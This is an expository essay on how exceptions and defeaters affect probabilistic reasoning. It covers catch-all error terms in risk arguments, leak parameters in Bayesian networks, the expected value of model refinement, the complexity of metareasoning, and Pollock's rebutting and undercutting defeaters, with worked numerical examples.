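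They also praise the black-hole analysis for combining three arguments. Several theories imply that the black holes would decay at once. If they did not, known physics suggests that they would keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have exposed any danger. If both arguments failed, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars would still rule out black holes that grow quickly. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if there is a one in 10,000 chance that both depend on the same mistake, the chance that both are flawed is at least one in 10,000.

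### Inside and outside an argument

The collider case depends heavily on Pₒ(X), the probability of disaster if the argument for safety is flawed. Alexander (2010) suggests a way to think about it in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a LessWrong post that distinguishes the confidence a model or argument yields on its own terms from the confidence someone should have after allowing for mistakes in it. Suppose an election model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. The chance that the program has a bug, or that a staff member swapped the candidates' names, is far greater than one in a billion, so the reader should be less confident of a win than the model's figure implies.

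Alexander argues that someone who stops trusting a model should move back towards what they would have believed without it, which might be 50% for an election they knew nothing else about. This is a reply to the objection that a flawed model is as likely to be too cautious as too confident. Ord and colleagues reply to the same objection that when P(X | A) is extremely low, practically any other value is higher. An extremely high probability would be corrected downwards instead.

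On this view, Pₒ(X) is roughly p, the probability that the reader gave X before seeing the argument. Then P(X) is at least ε p, so an argument that the reader is 99% confident in can lower the probability by a factor of 100 at most. The rule doesn't change the probabilities in ordinary lotteries. Someone who doubts their understanding of a lottery with a billion tickets has no reason to think that the draw favours Bob, so his chance stays at one in a billion.

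For the collider, the rule shifts the disagreement to p, the starting probability. Someone who started at one in a million and allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw ends up at about 10⁻¹⁰, well below the limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Someone who started at 1% and allows the same chance of a flaw ends up at 10⁻⁶, which is above the limit. The rule is approximate because discovering a particular flaw may be evidence about the danger.

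The same reasoning applies to the objection that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for the pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

### Where ε comes from

One basis for the one in a thousand figure is the retraction data that Ord and colleagues discuss. In MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many never lead to a retraction, though they allow that physics may be more reliable than medicine.

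They also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and look for evidence about each. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on accuracy, so one error per thousand simple calculations is a plausible rate for risk analysts. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without allowing for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody then knew about, so rechecking his calculations would not have revealed the omission.

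These records give at best an order of magnitude for ε, and not even that for Pₒ. But *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings about the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that risk management always relies on rough and contested expert judgements. Decision-makers have to use these judgements when doing nothing is one of the options.

Reflective Altruism's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to a common way of using such judgements. Someone assigns an implausible claim a probability of, say, 1% without offering much new evidence, then relies on the enormous stakes to make the claim important. People can nearly always name more such claims, just as critics of Pascal's wager can name more gods, which is a good reason to demand evidence for Pₒ(X) as well as for ε. Errors in published papers show that a safety argument may be flawed, but not that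 the danger is real.

Another option is to leave ε out. *Confidence in probabilistic risk assessment* proposes that scientists report their confidence in a set of probabilities separately, as high, medium or low. New data about frequent, minor events might make them more confident in a model without changing its forecast, and a separate rating can record that. But the mixture formula needs a number, so a rating such as "medium" does not produce a corrected probability.

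### Doubt about the doubt

An estimate of ε also rests on assumptions, and so does any estimate of how reliable that estimate is. For a single yes-or-no question, this regress does less harm than it seems to. If ε is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019, the probability that the assumptions fail is the average, 0.01. The results of the last few sections, including the formula for ε\*, then still hold, as long as the evidence bears on ε only through whether the assumptions failed.

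Ord and colleagues apply their method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept a report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that their corrected figure of one in a million is right. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, which is a tenth of their corrected figure but a hundred times the report's.

The regress can have a larger effect when someone is estimating a quantity and its spread. In *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, Taleb and Cirillo (2019) start with a bell curve and suppose that the estimate of its standard deviation may be too high or too low by some percentage, that this percentage is itself uncertain, and so on. If the error is 10% at every layer, each layer multiplies the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by 1.01. Ten layers add only about 10%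 to the variance, but it grows without limit as more are added. If the error starts at 20% and each layer's error is nine-tenths of the one before, the variance levels off at about 1.23 times its original value. Taleb and Cirillo accept that people have to stop somewhere, but want them to state that the stopping point is a subjective choice.

### Counting an exception twice

The mixture formula gives the wrong probability if the expert has already allowed for the exceptions. In Tweety's case, the remaining 0.1 covered penguins and broken wings, so anyone who reads 0.9 as Pₐ(flies) and then subtracts something for penguins counts them twice. Laskey's definition rules this out in principle, because Pₐ is conditional on q. But an expert who says 0.9 may not know whether it means P(x) or P(x | q), so whoever builds the model has to ask whether it already allows for exceptions.

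A similar problem arises when people pool their opinions. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends stating two probabilities, such as 0.8 before considering what one's peers think and 0.6 after. If everyone reported only the second, anyone who combined the reports would count the same opinions several times.

### Naming one exception

When someone names an exception and gives probabilities for it, part of the unknown Pₒ becomes known. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (Tammet, 2026) gives an example from GK, a program that searches for proofs using rules with exceptions and confidence values. In the example, an animal is certainly a bird and is a penguin with confidence 0.6. The rule that birds fly unless they are penguins has confidence 0.9, and the rule that penguins do not fly has confidence 0.8.

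Without the last rule, the mixture formula gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × Pₒ(flies), which could be anything from 0.36 to 0.96. The rule about penguins fills in the second part:

| Case | Flies | Does not fly | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a penguin (0.4) | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Penguin (0.6) | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0 |
| Total | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

The 0.04 is unknown because GK does not treat missing support for flying as support for not flying. Tammet states that the 0.2 for penguins that fly is valid only if the 0.8 is the observed frequency of flightlessness among penguins and flying is the only alternative. If the 0.8 measured how reliable a source was, the other 0.2 would not be evidence for or against flying, and the 0.12 would move to the unknown column.

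Tammet also explains why subtracting the exception's support from the rule's confidence would be wrong. The rule should keep its full 0.9 confidence for birds that are not penguins, so these birds contribute 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Subtraction gives 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, as if only 75% of non-penguins could fly.

The evidence about an exception may conflict. In another of Tammet's examples, a conclusion holds with confidence 0.9 unless B, and there is support of 0.7 for B and 0.3 against it. If the program subtracts the support against B from the support for it before applying the rule, B blocks the rule with weight 0.4, and the support for the conclusion is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If any active proof of B is enough to block the rule, the weight is 0.7 and the support is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Each calculation is correct under its own interpretation of the inputs, so the designer has to choose an interpretation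 before the exception has a definite weight.

Naming an exception would help the doctor with the pneumonia patient too. Suppose that a single disease accounts for 0.008 of the 0.01 chance that the program's assumptions fail, and that 24% of people with the disease get these test results. The remaining 0.002 covers all unnamed exceptions, which give these results 4% of the time. These numbers keep Pₒ(e) at 0.2. Given the results, the original assumptions have a probability of 0.33, the disease 0.64, and the unnamed exceptions 0.03. If 5% of patients with the disease and these results also have pneumonia, the probability of pneumonia must lie between 0.35 and 0.37, instead of anywhere between 0.31 and 0.98 as before.

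## Deciding which exceptions to list

Naming one disease narrowed the range for the pneumonia patient from 0.31–0.98 to 0.35–0.37. But Laskey argued in 1990 that naming every exception a model-builder can think of would be "prohibitively costly", and simple counting shows why.

### What a full list costs

A full probability model of n true-or-false variables needs 2ⁿ numbers, so each exception added to the list doubles its size. An argument with m causes and k effects needs 2ᵐ⁺ᵏ numbers, which also double with each exception if exceptions are treated as causes. Three causes and two effects need 32 numbers, and adding five exceptions raises that to 1,024.

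Bayesian networks need fewer numbers, but each added exception still doubles the table for the variable it affects. A yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no direct causes needs four numbers, one for each combination of the causes' values. With one exception variable it needs eight, plus one for the probability of the exception. With ten separate exception variables it needs 4,096, plus ten for the probabilities of the exceptions.

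Laskey (1991) points out that giving every variable one exception variable doubles the number of nodes in the network. The network may become more complicated still if an exception depends on other variables, or if one condition invalidates several tables at once, as a power cut would for several sensors. As a shortcut for straw models, Laskey suggests assuming that an exception "breaks the link" between a variable and its causes and is independent of everything else. A broken wing roughly fits this assumption, since it grounds a bird of any species. With this shortcut, the variable with two causes needs only six numbers: the original four, one for the exception, and one for the variable when the exception holds.

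### The qualification problem

The same difficulty arises in logic without probabilities, where it is called the qualification problem. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates it with a rule for crossing a river by rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken, and the right size for each other. Even after a programmer has added so many conditions that the rule is almost impossible to apply, someone can still think of another.

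McCarthy then imagines giving someone a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The person proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since nothing in the puzzle rules one out. When told there is no bridge, they propose a helicopter, then a winged horse. When they hear the solution, they object that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

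McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, replaces the list with a single clause: the boat can cross unless something prevents it. The program conjectures that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. This takes very little storage but doesn't measure risk. The program reaches the same conclusion about a new boat and a rotten one until it can deduce that something is wrong with one of them. McCarthy accepts that the conclusion is only a hypothesis when applied to a real river crossing.

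McCarthy also argues that probabilities would not help, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they consider bridges or sea monsters and so have no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. Laskey's catch-all rebuttal partly answers this, since "something prevents the crossing" can have a probability. But probability theory does not explain how people arrive at the normal interpretation. In Laskey's program, the schemas provide that interpretation.

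*ProRAC* (2025) describes two related mistakes that language models still make when reasoning about actions. Sometimes a model fails to recognise that an action's stated preconditions hold. At other times it adds preconditions of its own and treats a possible action as impossible, much as McCarthy's puzzler did with the leaky boat.

### A leak for unlisted causes

The cheapest substitute for a list is the one in the Tweety example, where the missing 0.1 covers every exception. For a little more effort, a model-builder can list the main causes of an effect and give all the others one number between them. This works well with the noisy-or. If causes with independent chances p₁, p₂ and so on are present, the effect is absent only if all of them fail to produce it:

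P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Henrion's *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (1988) adds a base rate p₀, now usually called a *leak*. It is the probability that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present.

Henrion was working with a plant pathologist on a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root disorders in apple trees. One variable was growth late in the season, which makes a tree more vulnerable to cold. The listed causes were a warm autumn, late pruning and late fertilizing. The expert put the probability of late growth at 0.1 with none of these, 0.6 with only a warm autumn, and 0.8 with only late pruning or only late fertilizing. The 0.6 and the 0.8s already include growth from unlisted causes, so Henrion's formula divides that part out of each before combining them:

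P(growth) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)] × [(1 − p₂) / (1 − p₀)] …

For a warm autumn with late pruning, this gives 1 − 0.9 × (0.4 / 0.9) × (0.2 / 0.9), or about 0.91. Without the two divisions by 0.9, the answer would be 0.93, because the unlisted causes would count three times.

| Listed causes present | Probability of late growth | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | Expert (the leak) |
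| Warm autumn | 0.60 | Expert |
| Late pruning | 0.80 | Expert |
| Late fertilizing | 0.80 | Expert |
| Warm autumn, late pruning | 0.91 | Formula |
| Warm autumn, late fertilizing | 0.91 | Formula |
| Late pruning, late fertilizing | 0.96 | Formula |
| All three | 0.98 | Formula |

The expert had originally assessed all eight combinations, and Henrion found the two sets of numbers almost identical for most purposes. The saving grows quickly as more causes are listed. Ten causes would need 11 assessments instead of 1,024. In another part of the network, an extended version of the method needed 5 numbers instead of 18, and its results differed from the expert's by at most 0.15.

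A leak covers only effects that occur without a listed cause. The opposite exception, in which someone prunes a tree late and it still doesn't grow, is part of the remaining 0.2. The formula also assumes that unlisted causes are equally common whichever listed causes are present. The leak is an average over everything the model leaves out. Prescilla's 1% chance that the necklace would go missing without the maid's help was in effect a leak, and it was ten times too low for a day when the children had been in the room.

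Leaks have worked on a much larger scale. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, 1994) describes a medical network with 448 nodes and 908 arrows. All but 74 of the nodes needed leaks. Drawing each leak as a separate node would have almost doubled the network's size, so the team included the leaks in the probability tables instead.

Their software can also take a cause off the list. In the full network, an enlarged liver has many possible causes. If a doctor wants to work with only one of them, an infection of the bile ducts, the software removes the others and raises the leak to make up for them. For a yes-or-no disease with probability d that produces the effect with probability p, the rule is

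1 − new leak = (1 − old leak) × (1 − p × d).

Suppose the old leak is 0.05, and the dropped disease affects 10% of patients and enlarges the liver in 60% of those. The new leak is 1 − 0.95 × 0.94, or about 0.11. Pradhan and colleagues report a proof that the effect has the same probability as in the full network, as long as no arrows connect nodes at the same level. But the new leak is based on how common the disease is in general. If a patient has other signs of the dropped disease, 0.11 is too low, and the smaller network cannot correct it.

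### "Other" states in MUNIN

The builders of MUNIN, a system for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, tried to represent unlisted possibilities in the network itself, so that evidence could make them more or less probable. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990) explain the idea in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* with the example of Mr Holmes, whose burglar alarm can be set off by a burglary or an earthquake. The network could include an "other" variable, which is an extra cause of the alarm covering lightning, floods and baseballs breaking windows, or an "other" state, which is an extra value of an existing variable. For example, the burglary variable might have an extra value for when Holmes's mistress forgets the code for switching off the alarm.

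Jensen and colleagues report that people claimed fair success for this approach, but that it had three problems. One was that nobody can say what effects "other" has without knowing what it stands for. Holmes also has a seismometer, which would register someone walking around the house but perhaps not a flash of lightning, so it is unclear what reading to expect if the cause is "other". MUNIN's builders got their probabilities by feeding the network conflicting data and adjusting the tables until "other" became probable when it should, so the numbers are more like a smoke detector's sensitivity setting than estimates of how often something happens. A leak is easier to assess, because an expert may well have seen how often trees grow late for no listed reason.

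Another problem was that several findings can each be ordinary and still conflict when taken together. An "other" state responds only to evidence about its own part of the network, and combining these local signals into an overall one would have required extending the network drastically.

The last problem was computing time. HUGIN, the software Jensen and colleagues used with MUNIN, calculates with tables that each cover a group of variables and have an entry for every combination of their states. A table for five variables with three states each has 243 entries, and adding an "other" state to each variable increases this to 1,024. The method is also hard to apply to variables that are not discrete. Jensen and colleagues proposed measuring the conflict between findings directly instead.

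### Exceptions that could change a decision

A model-builder still has to choose which exceptions to list, whatever substitute they use for the rest. Laskey's 1990 paper suggests three rules of thumb for which exceptions to search for first: those that are probable, those that would change the target probability most, or those that take the least effort to investigate. These rules can produce different search orders, and the paper gives no method for weighing them against each other.

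Henrion decided what to include by asking whether it was likely to affect the decision whether to treat a tree with fungicide. He also worked out how much an error in one probability would change others. Errors shrink as they pass from cause to effect. When no other listed cause is present, late pruning raises the probability of late growth from 0.1 to 0.8, a difference of 0.7. An error of 0.1 in the probability of late pruning therefore changes the probability of late growth by only 0.07, and each further uncertain link shrinks the error further.

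Errors can grow when we reason from effect to cause. In Henrion's example, the weather records make it 95% probable that cold has damaged trees in the region, but there are no reports of damage. The expert put the chance of no reports at 0.025 if there was damage and 0.95 if there wasn't, which brings the probability of damage down to 0.33. If the 0.025 had been 0.1, the probability would have been 0.67. A small exception could make that difference, such as the office that collects the reports sometimes closing for a week. Henrion notes that this sensitivity arises because the two sources of evidence conflict. It therefore seems sensible to list exceptions first where a piece of evidence could overturn a confident expectation.

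### The expected value of refinement

Poh and Horvitz, in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (1993), give a general measure of whether more modelling is worthwhile. Let μₖ be the expected utility that action k will have once the refinement is complete. Nobody knows μₖ yet, but an experienced modeller can assign probabilities to its possible values. The *expected value of refinement* is

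EVR = E[maxₖ μₖ] − maxₖ E[μₖ].

The first term is the value of refining the model and then choosing the best action. The second is the value of choosing now. The difference is never negative before subtracting the resources used for refinement, and it is zero if no possible result would change the choice.

Their example is a host deciding whether to hold a party indoors or outdoors. The utilities are:

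| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0 | 1 |
| Indoors | 0.67 | 0.57 |

If the probability of rain is π, the party has an expected utility of 1 − π outdoors and 0.57 + 0.1π indoors. The two are equal when π is about 0.391. The host currently puts π at 0.4, so indoors is slightly better, at 0.61 against 0.60.

Suppose that further thought would give the host a more accurate π, equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5. There is a 45% chance that it will be below the break-even point of 0.391, in which case the host will move the party outdoors. The gain from moving falls from 0.10 at π = 0.3 to 0 at the break-even point, so it averages 0.05. The expected value of refinement is 0.45 × 0.05, or about 0.023. (Poh and Horvitz put the break-even point at 0.38 and get 0.0224.) If the more accurate π were certain to fall between 0.45 and 0.65, an equally wide range, the host would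 stay indoors regardless and the refinement would be worth nothing.

Some of their refinements amount to listing an exception. Light drizzle might not ruin an outdoor party, though the table above treats all rain as ruining it. Poh and Horvitz split rain into downpour and drizzle, each with probability 0.2, and expect an outdoor party in drizzle to have a utility of about 0.10. This exception raises the outdoor party's expected utility from 0.60 to 0.62, while the indoor party's stays at 0.61, so the better choice changes from indoors to outdoors.

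Other refinements add a condition that the weather depends on, such as wind speed. Suppose the wind is strong on one day in five, and the chance of rain is 0.8 on those days and 0.3 on the others. The average chance of rain is still 0.4. A host who checks the wind will hold the party outdoors on four days out of five and gain 0.10 each time, so checking is worth 0.08 on average. Listing the wind is worth nothing if the host has to choose before finding out about it.

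Poh and Horvitz also show that no refinement of this kind can be worth more than perfect information. A host who knew for certain whether it would rain could expect 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.868, about 0.26 more than 0.61. If the burden of investigating the weather would outweigh that gain, the host can ignore every exception that bears on the weather without examining each one.

The *net* value subtracts the effort of the modelling and of any extra computation. Poh and Horvitz suggest a greedy procedure that works out the net value of each possible refinement as if it were the last, carries out the best one, and repeats until no refinement has a positive net value. This can stop too soon, because it would reject two exceptions that each leave the host indoors but together bring the chance of rain below 0.391. Looking two steps ahead would catch such a pair but would take more calculation.

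To use the formula, an analyst must estimate the probabilities of the results of modelling that nobody has done yet. Poh and Horvitz suspected that expert analysts can estimate these intuitively, and proposed collecting statistics on the results of past refinements, but they had not yet tested the method on real decisions. The probabilities are easiest to estimate for exceptions that someone can already name. For a search that might find background exceptions, the best available guide is probably how often similar searches have succeeded. For embedded exceptions, there may be no record to use.

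### Choosing a model as a decision

In the party example, the host already has a model and a list of possible refinements. Laskey and Lehner, in *Metareasoning and the problem of small worlds* (1994), treat the broader problem of building and revising small-world models as a higher-level decision. The host chooses between the house and the garden at the lower level, while the options at the upper level include using the present model, adding an exception to it, or replacing it. The value of each option depends on the lower-level choice it leads to and on how much work the modelling takes.

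Ordinary Bayesian theory offers little help with the upper level. Its axioms imply that an agent's beliefs about everything are already coherent, and such an agent would have no need to build small worlds (Lehner and Laskey, *Towards a theory of small worlds*, 1993).

We therefore need another standard for judging a small world. In the 1992 paper, Laskey proposed asking how closely the agent's search through small worlds approximates a larger model that the agent would prefer but cannot compute. She proved that the two sets of forecasts eventually agree under certain conditions, one of which is that the search keeps returning to every model in a finite set. The result concerns the infinitely long run, so it is little help to someone who has only an afternoon to look for exceptions. Laskey acknowledges that short-term performance matters more in practice and depends on having good signs of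 which model to try next.

### The cost of deciding what to think about

Deciding what to reason about is called *metareasoning*, and it takes effort too. Suppose refining the rain probability is worth 0.023 to the host and takes effort equivalent to 0.015, for a net gain of 0.008. If working this out takes effort equivalent to another 0.010, the host would have done better to choose a location straight away. The host could first ask whether the calculation was worth doing, but that would take another calculation, and so on. To end the regress, the host has to follow a rule without evaluating it each time, such as always spending ten minutes on the most obvious exceptions.

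Even a single level of metareasoning can be very hard. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, study three versions. In the first, an agent divides its time among several problems and knows exactly how much each extra hour will help. Their example is a newspaper company that has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, the company can save at most 2.5, by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it should instead spend all six on the third city, which saves 4.

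Finding the best plan is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. It becomes easy if each extra hour always helps less than the one before. But Conitzer and Sandholm point out that many methods begin with a set-up phase that brings no improvement. A search for exceptions may likewise turn up nothing for a long time and then something important.

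The second version is about choosing which of several actions to investigate. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig at all, and has time for only some of the tests. In their example it should test for silver first. If there is silver, it should test for gold, because copper is worth less than the silver already found. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. Choosing the best first test is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even if each action has only one simple test. The third version is about choosing a limited number of tests to find out what state the world is in, and is the closest to checking a list of exceptions. A restricted form of it is NP-hard, and the general form is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder still.

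These results are about finding the best possible plan in every case, so a quick rule might still do well in most cases. One way to get such a rule is to learn it beforehand. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, train a controller to decide when, where and how a planning program should plan. One motivating example is a robot crossing a radioactive area, which should stop to plan where radiation is low, then cross the dangerous parts without stopping. Most of the computation happens during training, and consulting the trained controller takes little. This matters because, as Budd and colleagues note, metareasoning has to use less computation than it saves.

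Researchers have developed similar rules for language models, which can use a lot of computation on reasoning before they answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026) trains a policy to continue reasoning only while the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the use of extra tokens, the units of text that a model produces. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) scores each stopping point as 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty per token. This score has the same form as Poh and Horvitz's net value, with further reasoning as the refinement. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested a learned rule on WebShop, a shopping task, where one model used 42% fewer reasoning tokens with similar success.

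Such rules may be less reliable for exceptions. *Settle* (2026) trains a model to stop once its answer no longer changes, so that it doesn't keep rechecking and restating it. But an answer can also be stable because the relevant exception has not come up. Prescilla, for example, had settled on the maid before her co-worker said anything. Oh and Lee's rule has a related weakness. Its training compares each early action with the one the model chooses after reasoning in full, so if the full reasoning also misses the exception, stopping early looks correct.

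Budd and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, assume that the planner has an accurate model of its environment. Someone deciding which exceptions to list cannot assume this, because they are trying to judge how accurate the model is. Budd and colleagues say that metareasoning with an uncertain model is still largely an open problem. The recent attempt they cite handles only small problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs.

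## How a defeater should change a probability

Listing an exception is useful only if evidence of it changes the right probability by the right amount. The size of the change depends on whether the evidence counts against the conclusion or against the reason for believing it.

### Rebutting and undercutting

Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, illustrates two kinds of defeater with an object that looks red. The object's appearance is a defeasible reason to believe that it is red. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a reliable person saying that the object is green. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case. If red lights are shining on the object, it might look red whatever its colour. But red objects also look red in red light, so the lights are no reason to believe that the object is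 some other colour.

Other researchers proposed a third kind of defeater, in which an argument based on more specific information defeats one based on less specific information. *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) treats the genuine examples as undercutting defeaters. If more than half of birds fly, Tweety's being a bird is a reason to conclude that Tweety flies. Learning that Tweety is a turkey, and that a different proportion of turkeys fly, undercuts this reason. If that proportion is 0.05, the same information is also a strong new reason to conclude that Tweety does not fly, so it is a rebutting defeater as well.

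In the necklace story, the co-worker's testimony is a rebutting defeater. With the earlier numbers, it would have lowered the probability of theft from 0.02 to 0.007 even if Prescilla had not yet looked for the necklace. The fact that the children had been playing in the room is an undercutting defeater. By itself, it does not change the 0.02, because it has no bearing on whether the maid would steal. It matters only once the necklace is missing, when it makes the disappearance weaker evidence against her.

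Laskey's term "rebuttal" covers both rebutting and undercutting defeaters. "Someone else took it" rebuts the claim that the maid did. Many of the exceptions that worried Laskey, such as a disrupted sensor or the catch-all "other things not being equal", are undercutting. They mean that a stated probability does not apply, without giving a reason to believe the opposite conclusion.

The kind of defeat is also independent of the four levels of access. A sensor fault undercuts the sensor's readings whether the designers listed the fault, could have found it by searching, or had no concept of it.

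### Definitions in terms of probability

Let H be the conclusion, E the evidence for it and D the new information. D rebuts H if D alone lowers the probability of H, so that P(H | D) < P(H).

Undercutting is harder to define. One definition is that D undercuts if E supports H less strongly once D is known. This requires a measure of support, such as the likelihood ratio. Learning about the children lowered the missing necklace's likelihood ratio from 100 to 10, while the co-worker's testimony left it at 100. This definition works better than one that counts anything that lowers the probability that H had given E, because the co-worker's testimony does that too.

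Whether a defeater counts as undercutting can depend on how we measure support. Suppose we measure it by how much E adds to the probability of H. Without the co-worker's testimony, the disappearance raises the probability of theft from 0.02 to 0.67, a gain of 0.65. With the testimony, the probability rises from 0.007 to 0.40, a gain of only about 0.39. By this measure, the testimony undercuts as well as rebuts. Nobody has shown that one measure is right for every purpose, so there may be several legitimate notions of undercutting.

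Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, gives a version of the red-light example in which every measure agrees. Sabeen is about to look at a cube that is equally likely to be red or green. The light in the room is normal with probability 0.9. Otherwise it is a trick light, which makes the cube look red or green at random, whatever its real colour. In 200 such rooms, the expected numbers are:

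| | Looks red | Looks green |
|---|---|---|
| Normal light, red cube | 90 | 0 |
| Normal light, green cube | 0 | 90 |
| Trick light, red cube | 5 | 5 |
| Trick light, green cube | 5 | 5 |

The cube looks red in 100 rooms and is red in 95 of those, so seeing it look red raises Sabeen's probability from 0.5 to 0.95. If she then discovers the trick light, only ten of the 100 rooms remain, and the cube is red in five of them, so her probability returns to 0.5. The trick light is a pure undercutting defeater, because discovering it before looking would have left her probability at 0.5.

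Weaker evidence of a trick light lowers the probability of red by less. If a rumour about the building raises the probability of a trick light to 0.4, the probability of red is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the rumour turns out to be baseless, the probability of red returns to 0.95. The model needs no special rule for defeaters that are themselves defeated.

Some defeaters cancel a piece of evidence and also count against the conclusion, which philosophers call *hybrid* defeat. Suppose an employer thinks that Ada is honest with probability 0.7, then moves to 0.9 after receiving a glowing reference. If the employer learns that the referee had confused Ada with someone else, it is sensible to return to 0.7. If the employer learns instead that Ada forged the reference, the probability should fall well below 0.7, because the forgery undercuts the reference and is also evidence of dishonesty.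 Alexander's advice to move back towards what one would have believed without a failed argument therefore suits pure undercutters, but it leaves the probability too high when the failure is itself evidence against the conclusion.

An undercutter can even leave the probability unchanged. Suppose Sabeen reads a notice on her door saying that the room has a trick light and that 95% of the cubes in trick-lit rooms are red. The cube's appearance would then be worthless as evidence, but her probability would still be 0.95.

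Information can also support a conclusion by itself but defeat it when combined with other information. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a 0.2 chance of bringing a cake to a party, independently of each other. The probability of exactly one cake is 0.32. If the host learns only that Ann is bringing one, the probability rises to 0.8, and it would rise by the same amount if the host learned only that Ben is. If the host learns that both are, it falls to 0. Whether the information about Ben is a defeater therefore depends on what the host already knows about Ann.

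### Same probabilities, different causes

Even a complete table of probabilities may not be enough to determine what kind of defeat has occurred. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease. A blood test is borderline for 10% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones. For the rest, it is positive if they are ill and negative if they are healthy. A clerk copies each result onto a form that has boxes only for "positive" and "negative", and ticks each box equally often when the result is borderline.

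A doctor who reads "positive" on the form should believe with probability 0.95 that the patient is ill. If the doctor then sees the original borderline result, the probability drops to 0.5. Every number is the same as in Sabeen's table, with "ill" in place of "red", "the form is marked positive" in place of "looks red", and "borderline" in place of "trick light".

But the trick light interferes from outside with the process that leads from the cube's colour to its appearance, while the borderline result is a step in the process that leads from the disease to the form. Once the doctor has seen the result, the form provides no further evidence about the disease, because all its information about the patient came through the result. Philosophers say that the result *screens off* the form from the disease. Similarly, if someone hears a story from Alice and then hears it from Bob, her only source,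 Alice's account provides no further evidence that the story is true.

A causal model, such as a Bayesian network, can separate the two cases, but no definition that uses only the probabilities of these three statements can. The difference affects how Sabeen and the doctor should get better evidence, but not what they should believe now. Sabeen should change the bulb, whereas the doctor should repeat the test, because a better form would not help with a borderline result.

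### Pollock's case against probability

Pollock thought that reasons differ in strength but that strength does not behave like probability. In *Arguments and Their Strength*, Verheij identifies two main objections behind this view.

In logic, anyone who has established P and Q separately may conclude "P and Q". But "P and Q" can be less probable than either part, so a theory that requires a conclusion to be probable enough would sometimes forbid this step. Pollock thought such a theory would rule out ordinary reasoning from several premises.

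The other objection is about necessary truths, which have probability 1 whether or not anyone has proved them. If justification were probability, Pollock argued, people would have been justified in believing Fermat's last theorem for centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it.

Pollock used a *weakest-link* principle instead. If nothing else bears on a conclusion, it is as justified as the weakest premise or reason in the argument for it. He also denied that two separate arguments for a conclusion can justify it more than the better one alone. In his earlier work, a defeater too weak to defeat an argument outright had no effect on it. By 2001 he had concluded that such a defeater can still reduce the degree of justification, and that several defeaters can sometimes together defeat an argument that none could defeat alone.

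Verheij replies to the first objection by accepting that people shouldn't always combine conclusions. If two witnesses name different culprits, each accusation has some support, but the claim that both are true may have none. He replies to the second objection by distinguishing what an ideal standard supports from what a person has managed to justify. For example, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an argument of strength 1, but nobody could use it until Wiles found it.

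Verheij seems right about the first objection. In the earlier example of twenty independent assumptions, the weakest-link principle would give their conjunction a strength of 0.99, although the probability that they all hold is 0.82. Pollock's ban on adding up reasons creates a similar problem. If two independent witnesses would each raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.8, together they should raise it to 0.94, but the ban would leave it at 0.8. Leaving it at 0.8 is correct if the second witness only repeats the first, but a Bayesian network can represent that repetition directly.

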